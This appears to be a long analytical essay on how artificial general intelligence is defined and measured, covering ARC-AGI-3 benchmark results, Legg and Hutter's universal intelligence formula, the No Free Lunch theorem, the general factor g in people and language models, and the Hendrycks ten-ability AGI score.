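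OpenAI had already argued that the testers' handling of memory was holding its models back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. That distinction seems right. The standard interface is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can learn, just as a pupil's usual marks are better evidence than her marks on a day when she lost her glasses.

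With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation was surprised because it had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even when they solved the games. Astra instead wrote itself shorthand notes on where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

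Astra was efficient in its moves but expensive to run. The higher score cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet's formula doesn't include money or computing time. An employer would care about both, but they have little to do with how much experience Astra needed to learn, which was small.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* for November lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. With the standard interface, however, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, by 81.2 per cent to 70.3.

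The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it warned that Astra's score does not prove that a machine has this ability. The games all have fixed rules and definite goals and fit on a small grid, unlike the work of learning to run a dental practice. The foundation plans to release a fourth version of the benchmark in early 2027, which Faisal says will test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

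### Training for a test of learning

Learning an unfamiliar game in few moves is itself a task that developers can train a system to do, so a high score might show only that the system was trained for it.

The foundation believes this happened with its earlier tests, which used static puzzles made of coloured grids. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful ones, millions of times over. Each puzzle in the real test is new, but the model has practised on so many like it that it has little left to learn. *ARC-AGI-3* reports, as one piece of evidence, that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle as a grid of numbers and referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor which number stood for which colour.

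Specialised systems show how much preparation can achieve. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but one selected entry also used a model trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Faisal mentions a much smaller model, with 76 million adjustable numbers, that scored 35.69 per cent on the older ARC-AGI-2. A model of that size, trained from scratch, is unlikely to be good at anything else.

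Preparation can also fail to carry over from one game to the next. In an early experiment, researchers wrote supporting software for Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing three of the public games. On a variant of one game, the software raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without the software.

In Chollet's formula, practice on similar games would count as prior knowledge and reduce a system's efficiency. The ARC-AGI-3 score is based only on the moves within each game, so it doesn't correct for such practice, or for the years the human players spent as children handling objects and perhaps playing a lot of video games. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it can learn small games of this kind quickly, but weaker evidence that it can learn other things quickly.

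Better evidence would come from asking the same model to learn something quite different, such as an invented language or an unusual office's filing system, and comparing how much practice it and human beginners needed. Epoch AI took a step in this direction with its study of the board game Earthborne Rangers, but it tested models older than Astra.

A defender of the task view can add "learn something unfamiliar" to the list of tasks. That is reasonable, but it means the list can no longer be a fixed set of tests. Unlike a typing test, which an examiner can reuse every year, a test of learning needs new material each time. Even then, developers who know the test's format can prepare for it.

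### A sum over every possible task

Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, which predates Chollet's by more than a decade, shows how far this repair can go. They wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, human or not:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π (pi). The environment, μ (mu), sends it observations and rewards and responds to its actions. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Σ adds up these weighted rewards across every environment that a computer could produce and whose total reward stays between 0 and 1. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

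The formula accounts for learning, because an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in loses rewards while it works out what to do. But each environment is still a task, because it has a goal and a way to judge success, and its description doesn't mention the agent. Universal intelligence is therefore a weighted sum of performance on tasks, like the generality measure that Dhar and colleagues proposed, but it covers every task a computer could set.

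Legg and Hutter's weights still depend on the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the programming language, because a program may be short in one language and long in another. Suppose the shortest program for environment A is three bits long on one machine, and the shortest for B is five. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that scores 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B gets about 0.119 from the two together, while an agent with the opposite scores gets about 0.053. If another machine reverses the two lengths, the ranking also reverses, although neither agent has changed.

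Mathematicians have proved that changing the reference machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. But a difference of only twenty bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter's preference for simple reference machines is sensible, but it doesn't single out one machine.

Nobody can calculate K for every environment either, so a practical test has to approximate the formula. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) mentions a test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe that generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of different levels and speeds.

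Someone can therefore object that the task view ignores learning and still measure intelligence by tasks. Chollet's measure is also an average over tasks, and people have to choose which tasks it covers and how much each one counts. But under both his measure and Legg and Hutter's, a record of how well someone does familiar tasks is not enough.

### Whether chess shows that humans are narrow

Legg and Hutter's sum includes environments that no human could master, which raises the question of whether people are general at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are not. The other co-authors are Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who has long denied that human intelligence is general.

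They consider two reasons to think that humans are general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things. They answer that such an adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or write a symphony like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in almost anything. They answer with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He has specialised in chess about as far as a human can, yet he still loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. In their view, evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as moving about and seeing, and people think they are general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

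The argument shows that "good at chess" usually means good by human standards. But it doesn't distinguish how many things someone can learn from how well they can do each one. A family doctor treats a wide range of illnesses even if a specialist could treat each one better. Similarly, chess is within the human range because most people can learn the rules in an afternoon and improve with practice. Echolocation, another of the paper's examples, is better evidence of a gap in that range, since bats use it to navigate in the dark and few people can do anything similar.

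Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis said that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

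Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing universal intelligence with the ability to learn anything computable, on the grounds that humans have neither. Universal intelligence means acting well in all computable environments, which people plainly don't do. People also can't learn everything computable, because they have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

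Hassabis is right that being general doesn't require being good at everything, but his comparison with a Turing machine does little to support his case. A patient clerk with a rulebook and unlimited paper could also carry out any computation, just as de Prony's workers produced logarithms by adding and subtracting. This would show that the clerk can follow instructions, as a laptop can, but not that the clerk could learn medicine or work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

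The answer from Goldfeder and colleagues sets too high a standard for generality. Most rules that give a yes or no for every setting of 43 switches have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to store nearly nine trillion separate answers, slightly more than a terabyte can hold. A terabyte-sized AI system would fail to learn most of these rules, and so would Carlsen. If covering a tiny fraction of possible problems makes a learner narrow, then every learner anyone could build is narrow, and "narrow" no longer distinguishes a chess program from a person.

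### Yampolskiy and the scrambled eye

Six years before LeCun, Yampolskiy (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Human ≠ AGI*. He imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people would fail too. The joke illustrates that "human-level" and "general" are different requirements.

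Yampolskiy counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. A single counterexample is therefore enough to disqualify humans, and he offers several. Existing programs can recover a password from the sound of typing, or estimate from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes, and no unaided person can learn to do these things efficiently. The reasoning is valid, but the definition is so demanding that no known agent satisfies it. It also makes an agent's generality depend on what others can do, so a new invention could make a person less general even though the person hasn't changed.

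Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's, in which a surgeon cuts the million or so nerve fibres leaving each eye and reconnects them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that even an infant could not learn to see as well as other people do, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

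This is a good example of a built-in human assumption. How much it counts against human generality depends on how we weight tasks. A typical reordering of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits to describe, and Legg and Hutter's formula would halve the weight of a visual task for nearly every one of those bits, so the scrambled eye would count for practically nothing. But some reorderings are easy to describe. For example, we could number the fibres from 0 to 999,999, multiply each number by 7,919 and keep the last six digits as the fibre's new position. This reordering would probably confuse an infant just as badly, but its description is short, so the formula would give this failure more weight.

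People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map. Chollet notes that when psychologists ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems are similar in form, but only finding a short route resembles a problem our ancestors needed to solve. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and that generality comes in degrees.

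ARC-AGI-3 is slanted toward human abilities in the same way. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on people and dropped or revised those that proved too hard. A test made this way can show whether a machine learns what people can learn, but it can't show what people are unable to learn.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue against generality using the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, roughly, any two methods of searching for a good solution do equally well on average over all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

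A small example shows why. Three closed boxes may each contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player opens one box, looks inside, and then chooses a second. Over all eight arrangements, every strategy finds a total of eight coins. Whatever the first box contains, either of the other two holds a coin in half of the remaining arrangements, so looking in the first doesn't help the player choose the second.

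Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always match, which leaves four arrangements. One player opens box 1, then box 2 if she found a coin and box 3 if she didn't. She finds five coins over the four arrangements. Another player also starts with box 1, but then opens box 3 if she found a coin and box 2 if she didn't, and she finds only three. The first player does better because her strategy fits a regularity in the boxes.

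The theorem shows that a learner has an advantage only if its assumptions suit its problems, so no mind can be better than every rival at every conceivable problem. This also applies to an AI that contains many methods and chooses between them, which Yampolskiy suggests as a way to avoid this limit, because a rule for choosing between methods is itself a method.

The theorem does not show that humans are narrow, or that nobody can build a machine as broad as a human. It gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, and nearly all of them have no pattern. But people and machines face problems from one universe, where objects persist and the same physical laws hold everywhere. Chollet makes this point about the theorem's assumptions in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. A learner whose assumptions suit our universe could do well at a vast range of real tasks. Legg and Hutter's formula weights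 problems unequally, so the theorem gives no reason to think that all agents would score the same on it.

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. They say that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will do better. This is a different argument from the theorem, and it assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the others. But a child who has learned to count apples doesn't have to learn again to count pears. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, and can hurt when they compete.

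Only experiments can show which effect is stronger, and the results so far differ. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built specifically to predict protein shapes, was a great success for specialisation. On ARC-AGI-3, general-purpose models now do better than systems competitors designed for the test, although the competitors had to use far less computing power.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. As they acknowledge, this is close to Chollet's definition, and developers would test much the same thing under either. Their main disagreement with him is over whether the word "general" suits an ability that has limits. In ordinary use it often does, since a general hospital doesn't treat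 every possible patient. But if a definition of AGI takes humans as its model of generality, "general" has to mean the range of things people can learn, and the definition should not imply that a machine can learn everything.

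## Whether abilities can be added up into one measure

Suppose Ana learns new booking software faster than Ben, but Ben is better with nervous patients and remembers every regular's name. Deciding which of them is more intelligent, or whether a machine has reached the level of either, requires combining these results. The fourth premise is that such results add up to a single level of intelligence.

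There is good reason to believe that people's abilities can be added up into one measure. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have since found it in many populations and sets of tests. This is why a single IQ score can be informative. If scores on vocabulary, mental arithmetic and shape puzzles were unrelated, an employer could learn very little about any of them from their average.

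### How psychologists extract g

Psychologists give a large group of people a varied set of tests and calculate the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that one score doesn't help to predict the other. They then look for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. This sum is the first principal component, and they call what it captures g, or the general factor. (Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test.)

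When all the tests correlate equally, a simple formula gives the share of the differences that the first component captures:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Here k is the number of tests and r is the correlation between any two. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give a share of 55 per cent. Ten unrelated tests give 10 per cent, the same as each test contributes by itself. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share among people at 40 to 60 per cent. That is a lot for one number to account for, but it leaves out about half of the differences, so two people with the same g can have quite different strengths.

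As Krakauer stresses, g describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities there are. If everyone on an island could do a hundred different things, but being good at one had no connection with being good at another, a psychologist would find no g despite the islanders' versatility. On a second island, people can do only three things, but whoever is best at one is always best at the other two, so g would account for all the variation in their scores. If a training course raised every islander's score on every test by ten points, the correlations would stay the same, and so would g's share of the variation.

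The "general" in artificial general intelligence usually means breadth, which the first island has. Correlations between abilities exist only across a population, so none can be calculated for a machine tested on its own. Psychologists' success with g is therefore not direct evidence that a machine's abilities add up to one level.

### Correlations without a general ability

Spearman thought the tests correlate because they all draw on one thing, a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists suggested that this one thing was instead the speed or efficiency of the brain's cells, or a particular network of brain regions. But the same correlations can arise even when the tests don't all draw on any one thing.

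Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed one way this could happen in 1916. In a version of his model with round numbers, the mind has 100 elementary processes, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in the others. Each test uses 50 of the processes, picked at random, and the score is the sum of the person's strengths in those 50. Any two tests share about 25 processes, which make up about half of each score, so the tests correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5.

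By the formula above, the first component of ten such tests would account for about 55 per cent of the variance, which is in the middle of the human range. Yet the model contains no general ability. A given process has only one chance in 1,024 of taking part in all ten tests.

Krakauer lists as evidence for g the finding that different sets of tests give almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95. Thomson's model can also produce such high correlations. If one psychologist adds up the scores on twenty of Thomson's random tests and another adds up the scores on twenty different ones, the two totals will correlate at about 0.95, because each set uses nearly all of the 100 processes.

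In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can guess what more new words mean. In a simple version of the model with two abilities, the final level of each is its own limit plus a quarter of the other's final level. A child whose limits are 10 for both vocabulary and reasoning reaches 13.3 in both. A second child with the same vocabulary limit but a reasoning limit of 16 reaches 14.9 in vocabulary and 19.7 in reasoning. The second child's vocabulary is better only because of better reasoning. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally across children, the final scores correlate at about 0.47.

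Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, keeps Thomson's idea that tests share processes but drops the assumption that every process is equally likely to be used. Nearly every test requires people to focus on a goal and hold information in mind, while few require them to rotate shapes. Strength in one process can't fully make up for weakness in another. Suppose a pupil attends to 90 per cent of the questions in an arithmetic test and knows how to do 90 per cent of the sums. If the two are independent, she gets about 81 per cent right. A pupil who knows just as much but attends to only half of the questions gets 45 per cent, and learning more arithmetic could not raise his score above 50 per cent. His poor attention would lower his marks in most other subjects too.

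Each explanation predicts correlations of about the right size, so the correlations can't settle which is right, but experiments could help. If there is a single cause, improving it should raise scores on every test, especially those most closely tied to g, while extra vocabulary lessons should improve vocabulary and little else. Mutualism predicts that the lessons would gradually help other abilities as the children grew, and Thomson's model predicts that they would help only on tests that share processes with vocabulary. A single cause should also produce strong correlations in very young children, whereas under mutualism the correlations should start weak and strengthen with age. Krakauer mentions that researchers have found signs of g in mice. Explanations that depend on teaching are less likely to account for this, since mice aren't schooled, but the tests given to mice could still share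 processes.

The fourth premise can be true of people even if no single cause explains why their abilities correlate. A consumer price index usefully summarizes prices without causing them, and g could be useful in the same way. The cause matters more when comparing people with a machine. If one mechanism were responsible for all human abilities, engineers who built that mechanism could expect the machine to have all of those abilities. If the correlations come from how human processes overlap, or from how children develop, there is no reason to expect a machine that is excellent at mathematics to be even passable at remembering what happened the day before.

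### The general factor in language models

Researchers have looked for a positive manifold in machines by treating each language model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this with twelve tests and 591 models, all now long out of date. The scores correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the differences in scores, more than is usual among people. Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" was a better word than "intelligence" for what they had found, because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge and there was little sign of the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

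Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58 per cent of the entries were missing. The main analysis used five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Only 19 models had scores on all five. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the differences between these 19 models' scores.

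Much of that could arise because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary among children aged four to sixteen, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. All the correlations stayed positive, so release dates don't fully explain the general factor.

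Krakauer also divided the models into periods and argued that the general factor has declined. On four benchmarks, its share was 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent in the following six months, and 64 per cent after that. This may be because companies first followed the same approach, making models bigger, and then began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning and tool use.

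The explanation is plausible, but the last figure comes from only four models and the others from eight and seven. As a check, Krakauer shuffled the scores to remove any real connection between the benchmarks. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores still reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty, and with four models chance would produce such a figure more often. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

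Another of Krakauer's results is weaker than it looks. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, and inferred that models gain in one skill partly at the expense of another. But the arithmetic alone would produce these negative correlations. The first component here is very close to an average of the five scores. Subtracting the average from five numbers leaves remainders that add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. With five tests of roughly equal spread, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

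For models, unlike for people, researchers can name a likely common cause of high scores across different tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the dominant factor on one large leaderboard appears to be a proxy for model size. Bigger models do better on most tests, so their scores rise together. But size is not an ability, just as a school's budget is not a talent, even though rich schools may get better results than poor ones in maths, music and sport.

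*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the largest recent analysis, used a leaderboard from 6 July 2026 that covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model set to a particular amount of reasoning. Among the 96 configurations with complete scores, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the differences in scores. The main factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of what the benchmarks have in common. Adjusting for release date reduced this to 59.6 per cent, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true change could be zero.

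Four of Zhu's benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work, and they did not form a separate factor. The average of a model's other scores predicted about 77 per cent of the differences between models on these four, and three factors predicted about 81 per cent. A single number therefore accounts for most of the differences between models on a leaderboard.

This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that two models with nearly equal scores on its index differed by 17 points at office work. A leaderboard includes everything from small, cheap models to the best in the world, and one number can sort such a wide range quite well. The same number may be little help in choosing between two models at the top, just as a reading test that separates six-year-olds from adults wouldn't help a publisher choose between two novelists.

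### Comparing machines with people on one scale

Even a perfect ranking of language models could show where a human being belongs in it only if the tests measured the same thing in both. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use with patients. One was Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles. People averaged 81 per cent on a version with pictures, but in a small pilot they averaged only about 44 per cent on a version with symbols. The models did better with symbols than with pictures.

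In another test, players had to find tokens hidden in boxes without opening the same empty box twice. People did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information. Only eleven people took part, and the models are no longer the best available. Still, on these tests, whether the machine or the person scores higher depends on how the examiner presents the problem.

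There is also evidence that a test can rank people correctly but machines wrongly. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a study in which Jung and colleagues ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires and then by their behaviour on corresponding tasks. The rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. These questionnaires measure attitudes rather than abilities, but ability tests need the same kind of check against behaviour.

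### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure machines on a human scale. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems against that standard from 0 to 100 per cent. The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed over decades from correlations between people's test scores. The model has general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

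Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each ten points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
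| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version gave GPT-5 a total of 58. The project's web page, also by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists only these two models, so the score does not show how much the models of 2026 have improved.

The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination no psychologist would expect in a healthy adult. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't store memories may reread a very long record of past events. They consider this inefficient and expect it to fail on work that takes days or weeks. Krakauer is less concerned about such aids, and compares testing a model without its tools to testing literate people while forbidding them to write anything down.

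*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the score with using a list of abilities that psychologists drew up before the argument about AGI began, so nobody could have tailored the list to a particular machine. But it distinguishes the list's origin from later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results, which make a large difference.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution (2026)* points out that Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, had earlier published a table of 16 broad abilities. It lists storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and divided the points equally among nine abilities, GPT-5 would have scored 61 per cent. McGrew's table also includes smell, touch, bodily movement, and the skill and speed of physical actions. Adding those five to the original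 ten, with a zero for each because GPT-5 has no body, would give 38 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. That choice is reasonable, but it raises the score by 19 points.

The same problem arises within each ability. Working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, is worth one point, while calculus is worth two. GPT-5 received no points for working out unstated rules. The suggested test is the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which the examiner changes the rule for matching cards without saying so. Haznitrama and colleagues found that the best models matched or exceeded people on a written version of this test.

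It is also unclear whether the human list suits machines. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model groups abilities by how people's scores correlate, and language models' scores may correlate differently. Ilić and Gignac could not interpret the smaller factors they found beneath the general one. Once the general factor was removed from Krakauer's data, school arithmetic grouped with programming, and competition mathematics with graduate-level science, whereas the human list puts both kinds of mathematics under one ability. Nineteen models are too few to establish a new grouping, but the result is a reason to check the human one before relying on it for machines.

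### Averages that punish a weak spot

An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 per cent with no ability to store memories, and they say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the average instead, by using what mathematicians call the generalised mean:

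M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The scores s₁ to sₙ are fractions between 0 and 1, and p controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

If a system scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on a tenth, its arithmetic mean is 90 per cent, but its geometric mean is 0 because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together. Raising the weak ability to 10 per cent lifts the arithmetic mean to 91 per cent and the geometric mean to about 79 per cent.

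Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24. Fourati thinks these figures are more realistic than 27 and 58, partly because they are close to the models' scores on some hard reasoning tests. For instance, two versions of GPT-5 solved about 10 and 18 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The agreement is poor evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the puzzles are and does not measure how much of human intelligence the model has.

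The measure also depends on which small number replaces a zero. A single zero would make the whole score 0, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent instead of the strict value of 0. Using one billionth would give about 8 per cent, and nobody can say which replacement correctly describes a model that stores no memories.

A more basic objection is that people can lack one of the ten abilities entirely. A mathematician blind from birth would get no points for visual processing, so her geometric mean would be zero and her arithmetic mean would be reduced by at least ten points. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of her intelligence. Henry Molaison would also have a geometric mean close to zero, though his IQ was above average.

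Fourati is right that some weaknesses matter more than an ordinary average suggests. A receptionist can't make up for forgetting every conversation by being excellent at calculus, though she could make up for a poor sense of rhythm, which is also on the list. How much one ability can compensate for another depends on the abilities and on what the person is trying to do, but a single value of p applies the same degree of compensation to all of them.

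Reynolds separates this question from two others. The first is whether points on different tests are comparable. Scoring both mathematics and memory from 0 to 10 doesn't make a point in one equal to a point in the other. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. If all models score 9 or 10 for knowledge but their memory scores range from 0 to 10, the ranking will depend largely on memory. The second question is whether the total predicts anything beyond the tests that went into it, which only further testing can answer.

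Any total also loses information about its parts. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared models' scores with and without it. The typical average changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. Gains on some questions had cancelled out losses on others, so someone who saw only the averages would have thought the extra text hardly mattered.

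### Whether any weighting is the right one

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no way of weighting the abilities could be correct.

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment.
2. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and a being can do well with some and badly with others.
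3. To turn this into a single score, someone has to sort the goals and environments into types, decide how much each type counts, and combine the results.
4. Nothing about intelligence itself settles how to do this. If one reasonable method gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as reasonable will give a very different score.
5. So any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary.

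Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the usual choices of which abilities to count favour our own species, since nobody considers people less intelligent because they can't sense electric fields in water. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They conclude that neither a single absurd mistake nor a high IQ test score shows whether a machine has general intelligence.

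Their case is weakest on human intelligence. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different human skills are only weakly correlated, and they doubt that general intelligence is real. But the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, is one of the best-established findings in psychology, whatever causes it. When abilities are strongly correlated, most sensible weightings rank people in nearly the same order, so a single score for people is less arbitrary than they suggest. This argument doesn't apply when comparing a person with a machine, whose strengths don't follow the same pattern.

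The argument's fourth step is hard to deny. Legg and Hutter's weights depended on the choice of an idealised computer, and GPT-5's score ranges from 24 to 61 per cent under the alternatives above, or from 0 if the strict geometric mean counts as reasonable. But not every comparison is arbitrary. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, and better on seven. Every weighting that gives some credit to those seven therefore puts GPT-5 ahead, and Fourati's stricter average does too. Nobody needs the right weights to say which model was more capable on these tests, although they would need them to say by how much.

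The order can also hold when one side isn't better at every task. A chess program beats every human at chess, but it would rank above an ordinary adult only if chess counted for almost all of the total weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept this, since they say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their argument rules out a precise scale but allows a rough ordering. Zhu's results suggest that such an ordering works fairly well among language models.

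It works much less well for comparing a person with an AI system, as definitions of AGI need to do. An adult who scored 6 out of 10 on each of the ten abilities would beat GPT-5 by 60 per cent to 57 if the abilities were weighted equally. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, as a university might prefer, GPT-5 would win by 66 per cent to 60. Both weightings are reasonable, so although we can say which of the two is better at each ability, there is no fact about which is more intelligent overall.

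A definition of AGI can avoid this problem by requiring full marks on every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues do this by reserving the name for a score of 100 per cent. A system with full marks on every ability scores 100 per cent under any weighting and any generalised mean, so the fourth premise is not needed to decide whether a machine meets the definition. It is still needed to say that a machine is 57 per cent of the way there, or that another improvement of the same size would nearly close the gap. The definition also still depends on which abilities are on the list and how well a human being has to do to earn full marks.

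## How much people differ, and what "human level" means

Hendrycks and colleagues list ten abilities, and what counts as full marks on them depends on which people set the standard. The fifth premise is that human beings, or some stated group of them, provide a definite standard.

### How widely adults differ

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a Survey of Adult Skills that tests people aged 16 to 65. The latest round covered 31 countries and economies. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives an average literacy score of 260 on a scale from 0 to 500, with a standard deviation of 55. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.)

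About 26 per cent of adults can at most find clearly signposted information in a short text. About 12 per cent can work through long, dense documents and weigh subtle claims in them. Within a typical country, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of adults is 140 points in literacy and 144 points in numeracy.

Average literacy scores also differ between countries, with adults scoring 296 in Finland and 218 in Chile. Suppose a machine scores 260, the OECD average, and scores within each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 55. The machine would then outperform about 78 per cent of adults in Chile and 26 per cent of adults in Finland.

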